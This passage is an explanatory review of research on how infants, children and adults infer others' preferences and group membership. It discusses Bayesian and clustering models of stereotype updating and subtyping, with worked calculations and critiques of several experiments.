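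Doan and colleagues also tested whether the infants had only learned to hand over whatever they didn't want themselves. They gave 20 more infants the training with disagreement, but on the second day the experimenter liked the same food as the infant. Thirteen of the 20 gave her that food. This is not significantly better than guessing, but infants following the opposite rule would have given her the other food. Across these infants and the 20 who had the same training in the first experiment, 28 of 40 gave the experimenter what she liked on the second day. Guessing would produce a result this far from half only about 2% of the time, and infants following the opposite rule would also have given her what she liked about half the time across the two tests.

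The delay is harder to explain. Nobody had predicted that training would have no effect until the next day. Doan and colleagues suggest that the infants needed one more example of disagreement, which the first test after training supplied, or that sleep helped them consolidate what they had learned. They also say that their samples were small and that the result needs replicating.

The experiment doesn't show which disagreements mattered. Infants in the successful condition saw two adults disagree with each other, but they also met one more adult who had different food preferences from their own. The second experience alone might have been enough. If so, the infants learned that others can differ from them, but not much about how others differ from one another.

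### One set of preferences or many

Doan and colleagues were testing a prediction from *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which models the child as a Bayesian learner who uses the softmax rule to infer utilities from choices. The utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its features, such as saltiness. Before seeing any choices, the learner assumes that the feature utilities follow a normal distribution. Economists call this model the mixed multinomial logit and have used it to predict which cars or refrigerators people buy.

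Lucas and colleagues explain the broccoli test by assuming that the learner decides between two hypotheses. Under complete pooling, everyone has the same preferences, and under no pooling, each person has separate preferences.

An ideal learner may for some time favour the hypothesis that people share the same preferences, even if it is false. The hypothesis that each person has separate preferences can fit almost any set of choices, so it gives a lower probability to the choices that people make when their tastes are similar. Lucas and colleagues call this penalty for flexibility the Bayesian Occam's razor.

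A simplified calculation shows how the penalty disappears as evidence accumulates. Suppose a child picks crackers over broccoli 90% of the time and a parent picks them 70% of the time. The learner compares the hypothesis that both people share one probability of picking crackers with the hypothesis that each has their own, and starts with a uniform prior on each probability.

| Choices seen from each person | Probability of shared preferences, starting at 0.5 | Probability of shared preferences, starting at 0.9 |
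|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two people differ by the same amount in every row. After ten choices each, the learner can still attribute the difference to noise, and the evidence slightly favours shared preferences, but after a hundred choices each, noise is no longer a plausible explanation.

Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who observes a parent's and a sibling's choices, and ten times as many of its own. While the child believes that people share preferences, it bases its guess about the experimenter mostly on its own choices, so it expects her to want crackers. Once it believes that people have separate preferences, only her reaction to the broccoli is relevant.

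With equal prior probabilities for the two hypotheses, the simulated child's probability of offering crackers first rose and then fell, which didn't happen with the real children. It did so because the disagreement in the experiment was much of the evidence for a child who had seen almost nothing else. A prior of 0.9 on shared preferences brought the predictions closer to the data. But Repacholi and Gopnik tested only two ages, and Lucas and colleagues proposed the stronger prior after seeing the mismatch. They suggest testing the same children repeatedly as they grow, which could show whether there is an early rise.

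The model makes two other predictions that researchers have tested. The first is that a child between the two hypotheses should respond to stronger evidence that the adult likes the boring option. Ma and Xu (2011) had 16-month-olds watch an actor choose a boring object six times. The infants later offered her a boring toy 44% of the time when she had passed over a larger number of exciting objects, and 9% of the time when the boring object had been the only option.

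Children who see more disagreement should also make the change earlier, and the training experiment supports this. However, Repacholi and Gopnik found that children with siblings, who should see plenty of disagreement, did no better than children without. Few of the children had siblings, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Learning how many groups to expect

Depending on its concentration parameter α, the clustering model can treat people as all sharing the same preferences, each having their own, or falling into types. The lower α is, the fewer groups the child expects. The 2017 paper explains the developmental change by letting the child learn α while also learning who belongs in which group. Gershman and Cikara describe young infants as strongly expecting broad groups at first, then losing that expectation as they find that people vary.

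Suppose a child considers only two values of α, 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Two people share a group with probability 1/(1 + α), which is 0.91 when α = 0.1 and 0.17 when α = 5. The child therefore starts with an expected probability of 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.83, that two people share a group.

The child then meets two adults who clearly belong to different groups. The probability of this was 0.09 under the low α and 0.83 under the high one. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.082 and 0.083, so the child's belief in the low α falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The child now expects two people from a new population to share a group with probability 0.53.

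If the two adults plainly belong to the same group instead, the expected probability rises only from 0.83 to 0.89. The child already expected this, so the child learns little from it. The model can therefore explain why infants in the training experiment changed after seeing experimenters disagree but not after seeing them agree.

The child's new expectation affects how it interprets a stranger's behaviour. If an adult disagrees with the child once, the odds that the two belong to the same group are halved. A child who starts with a probability of 0.83 would then lower it to 0.72, while a child who starts at 0.53 would lower it to 0.36. Only the second child would probably treat the adult as a different kind of person.

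Infants never see groups directly, so they should learn more slowly than the child in the example. If the two adults disagree about one thing, the expected probability that people share a group falls from 0.83 to 0.79, and after three disagreements it is 0.67. Both this model and the one by Lucas and colleagues update immediately, so neither explains why the trained infants improved only on the second day. One more disagreement would lower the probability further, but a rise from 7 to 15 out of 20 is a lot to attribute to a single example.

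What a child learns about α depends on the people they meet. A child whose family and neighbours mostly want the same things would keep a low α for longer, and might then too readily assume that strangers want those things too.

Gershman and Cikara call the approach of Lucas and colleagues a simplified version of structure learning. This simpler version is enough to explain the infant data so far, because an infant can pass the broccoli test by treating each person separately. Adding a step to the training experiment could distinguish the two accounts. After seeing two adults with opposite tastes, the infants could watch a third adult choose the same toys as the first. Infants who think in types should then expect the third adult to like the first adult's food as well, while infants who have only learned that people have separate preferences should not.

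### A model in which nothing carries over

The broccoli test suggests that young infants treat everyone as having the same preferences, but researchers disagree about when children start to understand that preferences are personal. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe two bodies of evidence that support conflicting accounts. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tests for computer models based on research with infants, includes the intuition that different agents have different preferences. The conflict may come partly from the tasks, since an infant who watches an agent reach for an object only has to be surprised by the wrong choice, whereas an infant in the broccoli test has to hand food to a stranger.

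The benchmark presents a computer model with eight short scenes in which agents move towards objects, then tests whether it can recognise if a ninth is plausible. The model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own probability of seeking each object and its own value of β, which controls how directly the agent moves. It starts with a prior on both and updates them after each scene. If an agent could seek a red or a blue object and the model started with a uniform prior, eight scenes of seeking red would raise the probability that this agent seeks red in the next scene from 0.50 to 0.90, but the probability for a new agent would stay at 0.50.

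On the task with separate agents, the model ranked the plausible ending above the implausible one in 99.2% of pairs. Three neural networks scored between 48% and 50%, no better than chance. The model is hierarchical because it combines evidence about one agent across scenes, but it does no partial pooling across people. A learner can therefore pass this test without types or any transfer between people. A model that relied slightly on evidence about one agent to predict another could probably pass too, as long as it expected the familiar agent to be more consistent than the new one.

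### Relying on an adult who likes the same toys

By the age of two, children can decide whose recommendation to follow based on whether that person shares their tastes. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Fawcett and Markson (2010) in which two actors each brought out an object four times. Each actor liked her own object and disliked the other's, and the first actor's objects were always more interesting. The children played with the objects so that the researchers could see which they preferred. Each actor then looked at a new object hidden in a container and called it her favourite, and the child chose one of the two containers.

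Children who had agreed with an actor about toys were more likely to follow her choice of a new toy than her choice of a new food. This fits the suggestion by Taylor-Davies and colleagues that people transfer agreement more readily between similar domains. In the econometric model, the difference arises because a new toy probably shares more features with the old toys than a food does.

The children had direct evidence about both actors, so dyadic similarity is enough to explain their choices. A simpler explanation is that the first actor had consistently brought better toys, so a child might have expected another good one without considering her tastes. Other children in the experiment saw the actors express dislike for the hidden objects, which should have made the first actor's container less attractive to anyone who shared her tastes. Lucas and colleagues found that these children's choices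 varied, and suggest that some may have ignored the reactions and treated an actor's having an object as a sign that the actor had chosen it.

### From a few members to the whole group

Neither the two-year-olds nor the infants in the broccoli test had to consider groups, but other researchers have asked whether children extend a preference to people who are connected in some way. According to Liberman and colleagues, infants who can't yet talk expect two people who like the same foods to get along, and two people who get along to like the same foods. Children could use other signs of similarity, such as moving in the same way, but *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children’s Social Preference Inferences?* points out that researchers have typically studied each kind of cue with a separate theoretical focus.

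Spelke, Powell and colleagues tested 100 infants aged eight and nine months on actions rather than tastes. The infants expected a new member of a group to perform an action only if they had seen more than one member do it. An ideal learner would already expect this after seeing one member. Under the clustering model's U-shaped prior, the probability that the next member will perform the action is 75% after one member has done it and 83% after two. Infants may be looking for a convention, which takes at least two people, or the experiment may not have been able to detect their weaker expectation after one.

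Preschool children can take into account how unlikely a person's choices would be by chance when they generalise a preference to others. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) had three- and four-year-olds watch a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box, then asked them twice to pick what the squirrel liked. On average, children chose the same kind of toy 0.96 times if the box held nothing else, and 1.67 times if only 18% of the toys were of that kind. A squirrel with no preference would almost never take five in a row from the second box. Diesendruck and colleagues (2015) found that when two people drew the same improbable sample, children expected other members of those people's social group to share the preference, but not people outside it.

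*Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences* (Vélez and Gweon, 2020) compared 97 four- and five-year-olds with 262 adults. Participants learned about imaginary creatures called Gazorps, each on a red or a blue team. Four members of each team picked their favourite of two unfamiliar fruits. Some participants then saw a new Gazorp's team colour and guessed which fruit it liked, while others saw which fruit it liked and guessed its team.

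The researchers modelled each team's preference as a separate probability with a uniform prior. If all four observed members of a team pick the same fruit, the next member should like it with probability 5/6, whatever the other team likes. The table shows the model's probability for each guess and the participants who made it.

| What participants guessed | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
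| Fruit, when the teams unanimously liked different fruits | 0.83 | 36 of 40 | 15 of 17 |
| Fruit, when only the Gazorp's own team was unanimous | 0.83 | 38 of 46 | 8 of 15 |
| Fruit, when only the other team was unanimous | 0.50 | 22 of 45 | 11 of 16 |
| Team, when the teams unanimously liked different fruits | 0.83 | 47 of 48 | 15 of 16 |
| Team, when only the divided team had members who liked the fruit | 0.75 | 40 of 43 | 14 of 17 |
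| Team, when both teams had members who liked the fruit | 0.63 | 39 of 40 | 13 of 16 |

The children's success at guessing teams is more surprising. In a 1986 experiment, preschoolers who learned that boys have a certain substance in their bodies expected other boys to have it, but didn't conclude that a child with the substance was a boy. In the Gazorp experiment, children also learned how common the property was in the other group, and they inferred the group from the property as well as the property from the group. A learner who sorts people by their choices has to infer each person's group from their preferences.

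The adults' answers closely followed the model's pattern, although their guesses about the team were much more one-sided than its probabilities. The children's answers differed from the model's in the second row. They saw all four teammates choose the same fruit, yet were split on whether the new Gazorp would like it, apparently because the other team was divided. If each child had answered correctly with the probability the model gives, eight or fewer correct answers out of 15 would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence from comparing the second row directly with the first is weaker (p-value of about 0.05).

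### When the other group matters

Vélez and Gweon suggest that the children were also learning how uniform groups tend to be. A divided team suggests that members of a team don't always agree, so the other team's four matching choices might be a coincidence. This is partial pooling between groups. It resembles learning α, because in both cases children use the people they have met to revise their expectations about groups in general.

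To test this, the researchers varied the team sizes. A smaller divided team gives less evidence that groups are mixed, so children should trust their own sample more. Among 300 adults, the size of the Gazorp's own team mattered but the size of the other team had no detectable effect, as the model with independent groups predicts.

Vélez and Gweon had preliminary results with children from one condition, in which the divided team had two members instead of four. The paper gives 30 correct answers out of 32, but its confidence interval and p-value fit 24 out of 32. If 24 is right, 75% of the children expected the new Gazorp to share its team's preference, compared with 53% in the first experiment. Samples this small could easily differ by that much by chance, so the evidence that the size of the other group matters to children is still weak.

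The explanation also predicts a smaller effect than the children showed. Suppose a learner thinks groups are equally likely to be nearly unanimous or thoroughly mixed, represented by Beta(0.1, 0.1) and Beta(5, 5) priors. After four matching choices from the Gazorp's own team, the probability that it likes the same fruit is 0.96 if the other team is also unanimous, 0.77 if the other team is split two against two, and 0.79 if it is split one against one. The effect is in the right direction, but the probability is never close to 50%, and halving the divided team hardly changes it. Some of the children may just have found a divided team confusing.

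The adults might have had the same general ideas about groups but set them aside. Vélez and Gweon suggest that adults assumed the team colours must matter because an experimenter had chosen to show them. Telling adults that the teams were arbitrary would test this explanation.

### Liking something and being expected to like it

A child may predict that a red Gazorp will eat the red team's fruit because the child thinks red Gazorps are supposed to eat it, rather than because the child thinks this one wants it. Preschoolers in a study by Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) made this kind of judgment, disapproving of members of an unfamiliar group who didn't share the group's preference.

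In the Gazorp experiment, each Gazorp chose its favourite fruit, and the experimenter asked what the new one liked. This wording supports the interpretation that children were thinking about what the new Gazorp wanted, but children who were thinking of a rule would mostly have given the same answers. To distinguish the two, the researchers could ask what the new Gazorp would eat if its team would never find out. Children should give the same answer as before if they were thinking of its tastes, but might not if they were thinking of a rule.

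The distinction affects whom a child should copy. If a group shares a taste, copying its members helps anyone with that taste, including outsiders. If the group follows a rule, an outsider has much less reason to copy its members, and even a member who obeys may end up with food they dislike. The children in the Gazorp experiment belonged to neither team and never had to choose a fruit for themselves, so their answers can't show whether they would use a group's preferences to decide whom to copy.

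## What happens to a group when one member disagrees

The children in the Gazorp experiment saw teams that were either unanimous or evenly divided. Many real groups have one member who usually goes along with the others but sometimes doesn't. Suppose seven of a restaurant's eight regulars always order the hottest dish, and the eighth, Sam, sometimes orders something mild. You could conclude that the regulars like spice a little less than you thought, or you could conclude that Sam is a different type and go on expecting the others to order the hottest dish. Your conclusion affects what you expect a ninth regular to like, and so whether you should copy that person's order.

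Social psychologists usually study such decisions in terms of stereotypes. *Structure learning principles of stereotype change* (Gershman and Cikara, 2023) defines a stereotype as a belief about how traits are distributed within a group, and describes three ways a learner can treat a member who doesn't fit. In updating, the learner counts the dissenter as an ordinary member and changes the belief about the group. In subtyping, the learner puts the dissenter outside the group and keeps the belief unchanged. In subgrouping, the learner puts the dissenter in a smaller group within the larger one and changes the belief a little. The psychologist Gordon Allport described something like subtyping in 1954, writing that people protect a prejudice by admitting a few exceptions to it.

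### One dissenter in a flat partition

The clustering model can produce updating and subtyping but not subgrouping, because its prior is flat, with no groups inside other groups.

Suppose seven agents have agreed on all eight issues, and the learner treats them as one group. With α = 1, the prior probability that an eighth agent belongs to this group is 7/8. Under the Beta(½,½) prior, another member of the group would share the seven agents' position on an issue with probability 7.5/8, or about 0.94, while an agent from a new group would share it with probability 0.5. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the eighth agent belongs to the group by 1.875, and each dissent multiplies them by 0.125.

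| Issues on which the eighth agent dissents | Probability that the agent belongs to the group |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.999 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.99 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.24 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.02 |

These settings are illustrative and were not fitted to participants' answers. The switch is abrupt because dissent is very surprising in a group that has been unanimous. When the learner compared just two people, one disagreement only halved the odds.

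The probability that another member takes the majority's position on a disputed issue falls from 0.94 to 0.83 if the learner keeps the dissenter in the group, but stays at 0.94 if the learner puts the dissenter outside. The group's expected positions therefore change most when the eighth agent dissents on two issues, which is enough to change what the learner expects of the group but not enough to make the agent an outsider. Kunda and Oleson (1997) found this pattern in people, whose stereotypes changed more after they met a moderate exception than an extreme one.

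Gershman and Cikara use the same reasoning to explain several older findings. One is that people change a stereotype more when several members each break it slightly than when one member breaks it completely. In the example, an agent who dissents on four issues has a 2% probability of belonging to the group. If two of the eight agents each dissent on two different issues, each has a 78% probability of belonging, so the four dissents now affect the learner's view of the group.

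An irrelevant oddity can also keep a stereotype from changing. In an experiment by Kunda and Oleson (1995), participants read about an introverted lawyer, and some also learned the size of the lawyer's firm, which other people had judged unrelated to introversion. Those who learned it changed their view of lawyers less. In the clustering model, any difference from the group lowers the probability that a person belongs to it. If the agent who dissented on two issues also differed from the other seven on a ninth, unrelated feature, that probability would fall from 0.83 to 0.37.

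People also subtype less when they are busy with another task. Gershman and Cikara suggest that mental load lowers α, because fewer groups take less effort to think about. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Groups within groups

To allow for subgroups, Gershman and Cikara replace the flat prior with a prior over trees, called the nested Chinese restaurant process. Each person first joins or starts a group at the top level, as before, and may then join or start a subgroup within it by the same seating rule. The tree has at most two levels, and a person is equally likely to stop at either level.

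In the example, seven agents are in one group with no subgroups yet, and α = 1. The eighth agent has a prior probability of 7/16 of being an ordinary member, 7/16 of starting a subgroup inside the group, and 1/8 of being outside it.

In this model, a subgroup's typical traits vary around those of the larger group, while a separate group's typical traits vary around the average for all people. A subgroup therefore suits someone who differs noticeably from the group but is still closer to it than to the average person. Sam might belong to a subgroup of regulars who like spice but not every night, while someone who orders plain rice at every meal would fit better outside the group.

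In one simulation, ten individuals had a trait value of 1, and the researchers varied the value of an eleventh. As the eleventh individual's value moved away from 1, the most probable structure changed from ordinary membership to a subgroup and then to a separate group. The researchers set α to 10 and picked the candidate groupings by hand, without fitting either to data. The simulation therefore predicts the order of the three outcomes, but not how often a real person has to dissent before others stop counting them as a member.

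The two versions of the model can also make different predictions about large groups. In the flat version, the learner is less likely to count a dissenter as a member of a larger group, because it is surer of what the members think. With thirty unanimous agents instead of seven, the one who dissents on two issues has only a 64% probability of belonging. In the tree version, a larger group tends to have more subgroups, so the learner can more easily place an unusual agent within it. An experimenter could test this difference by varying only the size of the group.

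Some indirect evidence supports the tree version. Hewstone and Hamberger (2000) told some participants to sort a group's members into subgroups by their similarities and differences. These participants changed their stereotype as much when a single member broke it as when several did. But because they were told to form subgroups, the result doesn't show that people do so unprompted, and Gershman and Cikara acknowledge that direct evidence for the hierarchy is scarce.

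### Eight faces and eight issues

*Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments that tested the theory. In Experiment 1a, 284 participants saw photographs of eight people and guessed whether each one agreed with a political statement, finding out after every guess whether they were right. They did this for eight statements.

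Seven of the people took the same position on each issue, with a 5% chance that any of them would take a different one. The researchers chose the shared position at random for each issue, so participants couldn't infer it from what they knew about liberals and conservatives. The eighth person dissented on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the issues, depending on the condition. The researchers call this percentage the deviance.

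Participants then rated how similar each pair of people was, from 1 to 100. Finally, they saw a new person, guessed that person's position on the last issue, and rated their confidence in the guess.

The researchers used a clustering model to estimate how many clusters best explain each participant's similarity ratings. They expected about one cluster when deviance was low, and two once participants had moved the dissenter out of the group. The table shows the average estimate in each condition.

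| Experiment | What changed | Participants | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Eight people, eight issues | 284 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| 1b | Six people, twelve issues | 273 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| 1c | As 1b, but described as a group | 278 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| 1d | As 1c, with a larger sample | 560 | – | 1.75 | 2.12 | 2.36 | – |
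| 2 | As 1b, with a party label | 277 | 1.63 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| 3 | Participant included, different dissenters each time | 309 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.20 |
| 4 | Participant included, same dissenters each time | 287 | 1.59 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

(The figure of 2.12 for 75% in Experiment 1c is probably a misprint, because the paper gives its confidence interval as 2.12 to 2.54.)

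In the first five experiments, the estimated number of clusters rose with deviance, and the dissenter seems to be the reason. In Experiment 1a, participants rated the dissenter's similarity to the others at about 84 on average when there was no dissent, and this rating fell by about 62 points over the full range of deviance. Their ratings of how similar the other seven people were to each other showed no overall trend.

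In Experiment 2, the researchers told participants that everyone they saw was a registered Democrat, or that everyone was a registered Republican. The number of clusters still rose about as much as before, even though the dissenter had the same label as the rest. In the earlier experiment on political allies, participants had sided with someone on the other team when that person's views fitted. Here, dissenting views set someone apart from the group despite the shared party label. However, the positions were still random, so a participant could see a set of Democrats who all rejected Democratic policies. Participants might rely more on the label if it predicted anything about its members' views.

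### How much of the cluster count comes from the model

Martinez and colleagues interpret the counts as a sequence from subgrouping to subtyping. At 25% deviance, participants rate the dissenter as less similar than the others, but the average count is still below 2, so the researchers infer that participants have formed a subgroup. From about 50%, the count reaches 2, so they infer that participants have subtyped the dissenter.

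The averages don't support such definite stages. If the count simply measured how many groups participants saw, it should be close to 1 when nobody dissents, but in Experiment 1a it was 1.61. Perhaps most participants saw two groups where there was really one, or the model's estimates were uncertain for many of them. The average also rises gradually from there, with no distinct change at 2. An average of 2 could come from participants who all see two groups, or from a mixture of people who see one, two and three.

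The statistical test adds to the difficulty because it only tests whether an average is below 2. In Experiment 1a, the average of 1.87 at 50% deviance was just significantly below 2 (p = 0.049), although the paper describes it as having reached 2. In Experiment 1c, an average of 1.88 was not significantly below 2 (p = 0.107), but that isn't evidence that participants saw two groups.

The count also depends on settings that the researchers chose. They gave the clustering model's concentration parameter, α, an exponential prior with a parameter of 2. The average α under this prior is 2 if the software treats that parameter as a mean, or 0.5 if it treats it as a rate. Before the model uses any ratings, the expected number of clusters among eight people is about 3.7 with α at 2 and about 2 with α at 0.5. The prior might explain part of the 1.61.

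Another setting controls how much a participant's ratings can vary within a cluster. If the ratings run from 0 to 1 in the model and the setting follows the usual convention, the prior implies a standard deviation of about 22 points on the 100-point scale. The smaller this standard deviation, the more clusters the model would tend to split people into.

The settings were the same in every condition, so they can't have produced the rise alone. Participants rated the dissenter as less and less similar to the others. But the settings affect where the average crosses 2, which is the basis for placing subtyping at 50%. The data are public, so someone could repeat the analysis with other values and see how far the crossing moves.

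A different model might describe people by their features instead of sorting them into groups. Navarro and Griffiths, in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Features from Similarity Judgments*, infer how many features people use when they judge similarity, assuming that things seem more alike when they share more features. Such a model could describe the dissenter as having some of the group's features and lacking others, so the researcher wouldn't have to decide whether the dissenter was inside or outside the group.

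The evidence for subgrouping is weaker still. Besides the count, it consists of a somewhat lower similarity rating for someone who dissented on a quarter of the issues. Participants who noticed how often that person disagreed would give the same rating even if they saw a single group with no subgroup inside it. A subgroup with only one member is also hard to recognise. A better test would include two or three dissenters who agree with each other, and check whether participants expect them to share new opinions while still resembling the larger group.

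Martinez and colleagues also compare the 25% at which the supposed subgroup appears with the share of dissenters that can overturn a social norm. But their 25% is the share of issues on which one person dissents, while the figure for norms is a share of people. They also tested no level between zero and 25%, so participants might have begun to separate the dissenter after fewer disagreements.

### The prediction that failed

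Sorting people into groups helps someone decide whom to copy only if it changes what they expect from a member whose choices they haven't seen. The question about the new person tests this more directly than the cluster counts do.

The researchers predicted that confidence would fall as deviance rose from 0% to 50%, because the dissenter would make the group seem less uniform. Confidence would then recover as participants moved the dissenter out of the group. To test this, the researchers fitted one line to the conditions from 0% to 50% and another to those from 50% to 100%. The table shows the slopes as changes on the 100-point confidence scale.

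| Experiment | Change from 0% to 50% | Change from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | −7 | −7 |
| 1b | −8 | −7 |
| 1c | −13 | −2 |
| 1d (25% to 75% only) | −4 | +2 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 |
| 3 | −21 | +23 |
| 4 | −19 | +29 |

In the first five experiments, the only significant change was the fall in Experiment 1c. Confidence rose after 50% only in Experiment 1d, by a trivial amount. The researchers tried to make the effect easier to find by giving participants more information about each person, telling them that the people formed a group, and then doubling the sample, but none of this produced a significant recovery. In Experiment 1c, participants who said they liked order and routine showed a hint of a recovery, but Experiment 1d didn't confirm it.

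The table below shows whether the clustering model predicts a recovery. It gives the probability that a newcomer shares the majority's position on the last issue, using the flat model and the settings of the worked example. The probabilities are averaged over whether the dissenter disagreed on that issue. The bottom row is for a participant who forms no groups and just counts how many of the eight people took each position.

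| What the participant assumes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer belongs with the majority | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The newcomer could belong to any group | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| There are no groups | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

As deviance rises, the probability falls and then recovers only if the participant is sure the newcomer belongs with the majority. Even then, the dip is about two percentage points, which an experiment with fewer than 60 people per condition would be very unlikely to detect. The question called the newcomer a new person to the group, but "the group" could easily have included the dissenter. A participant who thinks the newcomer might be another dissenter should become steadily less confident as deviance rises, and so should one who only counts positions.

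The failure therefore doesn't refute the clustering model, but it does count against the researchers' account of how subtyping protects a stereotype, since they made the prediction in advance and repeatedly failed to confirm it. These experiments also provide no evidence that the groups participants formed affected what they expected of a stranger.

### When the participant is in the group

In Experiments 3 and 4, participants belonged to the collective themselves. They named their party, and the researchers then told them that the eight people they were about to see supported it too. On each issue, participants gave their own answer before guessing everyone else's. Confidence now fell and recovered as predicted, and the changes were large and significant.

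Martinez and colleagues conclude that people use groups as the model predicts once they belong to the group themselves. They considered whether participants' own answers had made the group's positions more politically coherent. This seems unlikely, because only two of the fifteen issues consistently divided supporters of the two parties.

However, deviance was also defined differently in these experiments, as the share of the eight people who disagreed with the participant. At 0%, all eight took the participant's position, at 50% they were split four against four, and at 100% all eight took the opposite position. A participant who only counted positions would confidently predict a newcomer's position at 0% and 100%, where all eight agreed with one another, but would have no basis for a prediction at 50%. With the same prior as before, the probability that a newcomer takes the more common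 position would be 0.94 at 0% and 100%, 0.72 at 25% and 75%, and 0.50 at 50%.

Counting positions can therefore explain the fall and recovery in Experiments 3 and 4, as well as the general decline in the earlier ones, without assuming any groups. To find out whether membership matters, the researchers would have to vary it alone. They could include the participant, keep seven people in agreement, and vary how often the eighth dissents, as in Experiment 1a. They could also reanalyze the data from Experiments 1a to 2. If participants were counting, they should have been less confident when the dissenter disagreed on the last issue than when the dissenter agreed on it.

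In Experiment 3, different people disagreed with the participant on each issue, so between 25% and 75% disagreement no one dissented consistently. In Experiment 4, the same people disagreed with the participant on every issue. The cluster count jumped to 2.58 at 25% and then stayed about level, which makes sense because even at 25% two people never agreed with the participant. The jump doesn't mean that participants had become quicker to exclude someone for occasional dissent.

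In the 100% condition, the participant was the odd one out. In both experiments, people in this condition rated themselves as much less similar to the others than the others were to each other. Someone in this position has learned that none of these people is a good choice to copy, even though they all support the same party.

### A measure found afterwards

The researchers suspected that confidence about a newcomer was a poor measure of a stereotype, so they looked for a better one in the similarity ratings. Majority members agreed with each other equally often in every condition of Experiment 1a, but participants rated them as slightly less alike at intermediate levels of deviance than at either extreme. This would make sense if an occasional dissenter makes the whole group seem less alike until participants no longer place that person in it.

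With this measure, the ratings fell between 0% and 50% in every experiment and rose again afterwards in five of the seven, though some of these changes weren't significant. The ratings didn't rise again in Experiment 1d, which had the largest sample, or in Experiment 2. The researchers found the pattern in the same data they used to test it, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Experiment 3 shouldn't count in its favour, because participants who rated people as less alike at intermediate levels were rating them accurately. At 25%, two of the eight people dissented on each issue, so a given pair agreed only 57% of the time. At 50%, a pair agreed 43% of the time, and at 100% they always agreed.

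In the other experiments, imperfect memory could produce the same dip. Someone who dissents half the time is easier to confuse with the rest than someone who dissents every time, and a participant who attributes one of the dissenter's answers to somebody else will think the majority is less united than it is. An experimenter could check this by leaving everyone's answers on the screen while participants give their ratings. If the dip disappeared, it probably came from memory rather than from how participants grouped people.

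## Explaining the same behaviour by graded similarity, without groups

A learner could treat similarity as a matter of degree and rely more on people who are more like it, without sorting anyone into groups. For example, it could treat the orders of Sam, the regular who sometimes orders mild food, as a slightly less reliable guide than the other regulars' orders. It wouldn't have to decide whether Sam belongs with them.

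The simplest graded account relies on dyadic similarity, or how similar two people are to each other. The experiments that kept pairwise overlap equal showed that this can't be the whole explanation. Other graded accounts use more information than the record of a single pair.

### Looking for salt in someone else's ocean

Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, studied how people learn from others whose rewards are similar but not identical to their own. Participants played in groups of four, as scientists who each collected a different kind of salt from an alien ocean. Each player had a separate grid of 121 tiles and 14 clicks per round. Neighbouring tiles held similar amounts of salt. Any two players' grids had a correlation of about 0.6, so the rich areas tended to be in the same places for everyone,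 but the best tile usually differed. A player who copied a teammate's best tile would do fairly well and could often do better by trying the tiles around it.

Everyone could see all four grids, with every click and how much salt it produced. Participants therefore only had to decide how much they could learn about their own grid from a teammate's result, and didn't have to infer what their teammates wanted.

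The model starts with a learner who plays alone. The learner estimates the salt on every tile with a Gaussian process, a method that predicts each tile from the ones already clicked and gives more weight to nearby ones. It then adds a bonus for tiles whose estimates are uncertain, and chooses a tile with the softmax rule.

The social version puts teammates' results into the same calculation, as if they came from the learner's own grid but with extra noise. Suppose the learner has no other evidence about a tile, and salt is measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a teammate finds an amount y there, the learner expects to find y/(1 + s), where s is the variance of the extra noise. The learner therefore expects y when s is 0 and a quarter of y when s is 3. The researchers capped s at 19, where the learner expects only 5% of y.

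They compared this model with three others:

- The asocial model ignores teammates.
- Decision biasing makes a tile more attractive if teammates have just clicked it, however little salt they found.
- Value shaping raises or lowers a tile's value according to what a teammate found there, but doesn't change the estimates for neighbouring tiles.

In simulations where the most successful agents reproduced, the social noise model took over every starting population. The best value of s was about 3.3, so that 23% of a teammate's result carried over. For a single observation at a correlation of 0.6, the right figure would be 60%. The best figure was probably lower because the model treats the noise in each result as independent, but two grids differ over whole areas, so several results from the same area can be misleading in the same way.

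| | Correlation | Model most likely to be the commonest | Participants whom the social noise model fitted best | Their average s | Share carried over at that s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.6 | Social noise (0.98) | 57 of 128 | 12.55 | 7% |
| Low-correlation version | 0.1 | Asocial (0.999) | 33 of 156 | 14.29 | 7% |
| Experiment 2, group rounds | 0.6 | Social noise (0.94) | 53 of 132 | 9.5 | 10% |

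Participants used their teammates' results, but much less than the simulated agents did. When the correlation was only 0.1, most of them ignored their teammates, even though the instructions were the same. People therefore seem to adjust to how relevant others' results are. Similarly, De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017) found in *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments* that online reviews changed people's valuations of consumer goods more when the reviews were more reliable.

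### How strong the evidence for the noise model is

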